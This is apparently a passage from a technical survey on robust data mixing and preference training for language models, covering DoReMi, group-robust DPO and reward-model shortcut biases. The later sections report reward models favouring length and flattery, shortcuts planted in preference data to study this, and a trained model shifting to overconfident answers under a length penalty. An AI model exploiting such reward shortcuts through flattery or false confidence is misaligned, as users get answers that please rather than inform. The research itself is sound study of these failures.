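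The resulting weights differ greatly from those of group balancing. The share of general web text, already one of the largest domains, rose from 11% to 61%, while scientific papers from arXiv fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the new mixture had lower perplexity than the baseline on all 22 domains, including those whose share fell sharply. Its average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks was 6.5 points higher, and it matched the baseline's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Choosing the weights took 8% as much computation as training the large model.

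Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples of very predictable text and gains little from more examples of very unpredictable text, so training on more text of medium difficulty can help with all kinds. In Waterbirds, by contrast, different classifiers work best for the majority and minority groups.

At one billion parameters, the robustly trained proxy had a higher perplexity than an ordinarily trained model on every domain, although its weights still produced a good mixture. Xie and colleagues suspect the cause is that the proxy applies its weights by multiplying losses instead of drawing more examples. The gradient noise that An and colleagues describe is a plausible mechanism. The larger proxy also produced different weights, favouring another collection of web pages, so the method does not find a single best mixture.

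### Equal shares as the baseline

On the Pile, Xie and colleagues compared DoReMi with the dataset's default proportions, which people had set by judgement. On a second dataset, which has only eight domains, they used equal shares as the baseline. One round of DoReMi was about as accurate as this baseline. A second round, which trained the reference model with the first round's weights, matched the accuracy of proportions tuned on the test tasks.

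Later comparisons are less favourable. *Aioli* (2024) reports that existing mixing methods did worse than mixing the data in equal shares on at least one of six datasets, by up to 6.9 points of perplexity. *TANDEM* (2026) trained models on seven domains, either with enough text to avoid repetition or with so little that text from the smaller domains had to be repeated. The table gives perplexity averaged over the domains.

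| Model size and data | Equal shares | DoReMi | TANDEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters, plentiful text | 25.7 | 28.3 | 25.4 |
| 160 million parameters, scarce text | 31.5 | 36.9 | 28.1 |
| 410 million parameters, scarce text | 29.6 | 54.6 | 25.0 |
| 1 billion parameters, scarce text | 29.9 | 56.5 | 24.4 |

When text was plentiful, the DoReMi mixture did worse than equal shares on six of the seven domains. Perplexity on books rose from 62.5 to 80.1, an excess loss of $\ln(80.1/62.5)=0.25$ over the model trained on equal shares. With that model as the reference, equal shares had an excess loss of zero, so they were the better mixture by DoReMi's criterion.

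The average validation loss favours equal shares because it counts every domain equally. *TANDEM* proves that an equal mixture minimises this average if the training and validation losses agree in each domain. Other proportions can help when data from small domains repeat and the model begins to memorise them. Its method starts two copies of a model from the same point, gives one of them extra validation data, and raises the share of the domains where the extra data lower the loss most, rather than the domains where the loss is highest.

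The same comparison covered fine-tuning. On six kinds of language task, a 500-million-parameter model reached 82.5% average accuracy with equal shares, 81.6% with DoReMi and 83.3% with TANDEM.

Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, reran DoReMi on 17 domains of the Pile and trained a final model with one billion parameters. Average accuracy on 13 tasks was 45.8% with human-chosen proportions and 47.9% with DoReMi. Training on general web text alone gave 47.8%, so most of DoReMi's gain may come from using more web text. The DoReMi weights also swung widely during training, because the model reads each text once and single batches give noisy losses.

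Yuan and colleagues instead learn a probability distribution over mixtures, which smooths these swings. Their method reached 48.5% with about a ninetieth of DoReMi's search computation. However, their search used a model with only one million parameters. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) found in *Olmix* that models of this size rank mixtures much less reliably than models with 15 million parameters or more. The rank correlation with the results of a one-billion-parameter model was 0.73 for the one-million-parameter models and above 0.89 for the larger ones.

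Chen and colleagues developed the data-mixing method for Olmo 3, a family of open language models with up to 32 billion parameters. They train many small models on random mixtures, fit a regression that predicts performance on each task from the mixture's proportions, and choose the mixture with the best predicted average, so the method has no worst-case objective. They also limit how often any text may repeat.

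*GRAPE* (Fan, Glarou and Jaggi, 2025) still uses group DRO, but its groups are the tasks that the finished model should perform. At regular intervals, the algorithm measures the relative fall in each task's loss and gives more weight to the tasks that are improving most slowly. It then increases the share of training text from domains whose gradients would help those tasks. For a model with 125 million parameters, average accuracy over six tasks rose from 40.9% with equal domain shares to 44.2%, and the lowest task accuracy rose from 23.1% to 26.1%. For a model with 700 million parameters, the lowest rose only from 28.1% to 28.6%. The tasks with the lowest scores have four answer options, so even the improved scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing.

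All these studies measured perplexity or task accuracy. They show that mixture weights affect what a language model learns, but they do not test whether it relies on a specific spurious feature.

### Preferences that differ between groups

After pretraining, developers often train language models on human preferences. People compare two answers to a prompt, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) does this without a separate model to score the answers. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ to prompt $x$, it compares the current model $\pi$ with the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ through the margin

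$$h=\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

and minimises $\log(1+e^{-\beta h})$, where $\beta$ is a positive constant.

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the average of this loss with its highest group average. The groups are sets of people, and the method adds the group's name to the prompt. The algorithm follows group DRO, except that it draws examples in their natural proportions and multiplies each loss by $N/N_g$, the total number of examples divided by the number in the group.

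They compared the method with plain balancing only on synthetic data, with two groups and 300 preference pairs. When the groups differed only in size, weighting by size came fairly close to the robust method. When they differed only in their answers, weighting by size changed nothing, because the groups were already the same size. The robust method had the lowest worst-group loss in both cases, and its advantage was large when the groups differed in both ways.

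To test the method on real opinions, they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They used each country's most popular answer as the preferred one and a random alternative as the rejected one. The robust method improved both the loss and the accuracy of the worst group. It raised the weights of the second and fifth groups, which are Egypt and Japan if the groups are numbered in the order listed. These two countries supplied 22% and 28% of the data, so balancing by size would have cut both to 20%, moving weight away from the groups that needed it.

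The fit to the worst-served country improved, but the experiment does not test for a shortcut. The model should use the country in the prompt, since the right answer depends on it.

The problem of fading weights also recurs in preference training. The DPO loss is the logistic loss from the earlier section on overparameterised models, and it can approach zero if a model orders every training pair correctly. The survey experiment used a squared loss with a fixed target margin, but a model that reaches this margin on every pair also has no error left to reweight. The four-parameter model in the synthetic experiments could not fit 300 pairs exactly. Gemma-2B could probably fit its roughly 2,500 pairs, so its gain may shrink with longer training.

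### Robust preference training without groups

Several later methods do not require dividing people into groups. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, guard against every preference distribution within a set distance of the training data, and report better results when preferences shift. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) applies the same idea to prompts, measuring distance by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

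If each prompt comes with a single pair of answers, the ball over prompts has the weakness that Hu and colleagues found for classifiers. The worst-case error over the ball ranks models in the same order as their ordinary error, so minimising it can favour a model that judges answers by length.

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) limits the uncertainty to the preference labels. If a share $q$ of people would prefer the first answer, the worst case moves that share by up to $\sqrt{\rho q(1-q)}$ towards the preference with the higher loss. With $\rho=0.04$, the shift is 10 points when people are evenly split and 4.4 points when 95% agree. The shift is therefore largest for pairs on which people disagree most. The method is less pessimistic than robust optimisation over a ball around the whole dataset, but it would not correct a bias that nearly all the labellers share.

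The newest of these methods, *TPO* (2026), returns to group DRO as one level of a three-level objective that also accounts for changes in prompts and preferences. This resembles the hierarchical uncertainty sets that Jo and colleagues use for images.

### Length and flattery in reward models

Many developers train a separate *reward model*, which gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The reward model learns from the same comparisons, usually by assuming that people prefer answer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. It can learn shortcuts that researchers can identify and measure, such as giving higher scores to long answers or to answers that agree with the user.

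Group balancing applies directly to reward models. Suppose the preferred answer is the longer one in 70% of pairs. A reward model that uses only length would score the longer answer $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ higher. Multiplying the loss on the other 30% of pairs by $7/3$ gives the two groups equal weight and reduces this gap to zero. But longer answers are sometimes preferred because they contain more useful information, and balancing removes that part of the signal too.

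The closest test of this kind of balancing in fine-tuning used models that answer questions about images. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected questions on which such models fail because of a misleading feature. The models scored between 35 and 67 points lower on these questions than on comparable ones without the feature, and changing the prompt did not help. Fine-tuning on a varied set of misleading examples improved accuracy even on kinds of shortcut that the set did not contain. Group balancing does not offer this, since balancing bird photographs by background does not reduce a model's reliance on watermarks. Raising the share of misleading examples brought further gains but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions, a familiar drawback of reweighting.

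Researchers have often tested whether reward models rely on shortcuts by planting one in the data. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to training answers so that it correlated with correctness, then varied the correlation in the test data. In the worst case, an ordinary reward model's accuracy fell to 47%, no better than random scoring at 49%. With another planted shortcut, based on concepts, it fell to 31%, which means the model followed the shortcut when it favoured the wrong answer. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) planted flattery in part of a preference dataset, and the ordinary reward model again did badly, especially when much of the data contained flattery.

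Both papers respond by changing the features that the reward model learns rather than reweighting the pairs. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also does this, by separating features that cause a preference from those that are only correlated with it. In its experiments, ordinary reward models gave lower scores to longer answers on mathematical problems, so fixed weights that correct a bias towards length in conversation could worsen the bias against length in mathematics.

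*Patterning in Practice* (2026) cites two methods that act on the training data. DORM optimises the weights of preference data, and Moya, Semendinger and colleagues train on ties. A tie teaches the reward model to give both answers the same score, so a tie between a long answer and a short one directly discourages the model from using length as a shortcut. Training on ties also leaves the other pairs at their original weight.

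*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) builds the reward from scores on named behaviours, each with its own coefficient. The preferences came from a language model, Gemma, which followed a document that explicitly discourages flattery, yet the fitted coefficient for flattery was positive. Refitting the reward so that undesirable behaviours could not have positive coefficients made answers depend less on the user's stated opinion. The study directly measures reliance on a named shortcut, which the pretraining studies do not. The method requires the developer to know which behaviours are bad, but not to sort examples into groups.

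### When one bias replaces another

Lower reliance on one shortcut may still not improve the language model that trains on the reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a language model with three billion parameters against an existing reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}.$$

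The experiment used four random seeds for each $\lambda$ value of 0, 4 and 8. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy remained at their starting levels.

Lamparth and colleagues conclude that training pressure had moved from length to confidence, and they compare this with the effect that Li and colleagues found in images with two shortcuts. A simpler explanation may be that phrases expressing doubt take up tokens, so a model can shorten its answers by dropping them, however the reward model scores confidence. Either way, anyone measuring only length would have judged the penalty a success.

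A better test set of answer pairs would not solve this problem. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a removed bias from one that has moved to another feature, even if the true quality of every answer is known. The reason is that training changes which answers the model produces. For a reward $r$ and a penalty of strength $\beta$ on departures from the starting model, the best possible model is

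$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

With the experiment's $\beta$ of 0.02, a reward advantage of 0.1 would multiply an answer's odds by $e^5\approx148$. A small remaining bias that is hardly visible on the test pairs can therefore dominate the trained model's answers.

The same gap affects probe-based corrections, which estimate how a reward model encodes length and subtract that part from its score. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested such a correction on data outside the probe's training set. The rank correlation between length and reward rose from 0.37 to 0.44 for one reward model and stayed at about 0.30 for another.

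Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published methods for countering biases in preference learning and found that none had enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias. Worst-group accuracy on balanced pairs would not be enough either, because it too is measured on a fixed set of answers. They recommend optimising at least two starting models against the corrected reward, or picking the highest-scoring of several answers from each, and then measuring length, confidence, flattery and correctness in the resulting answers.
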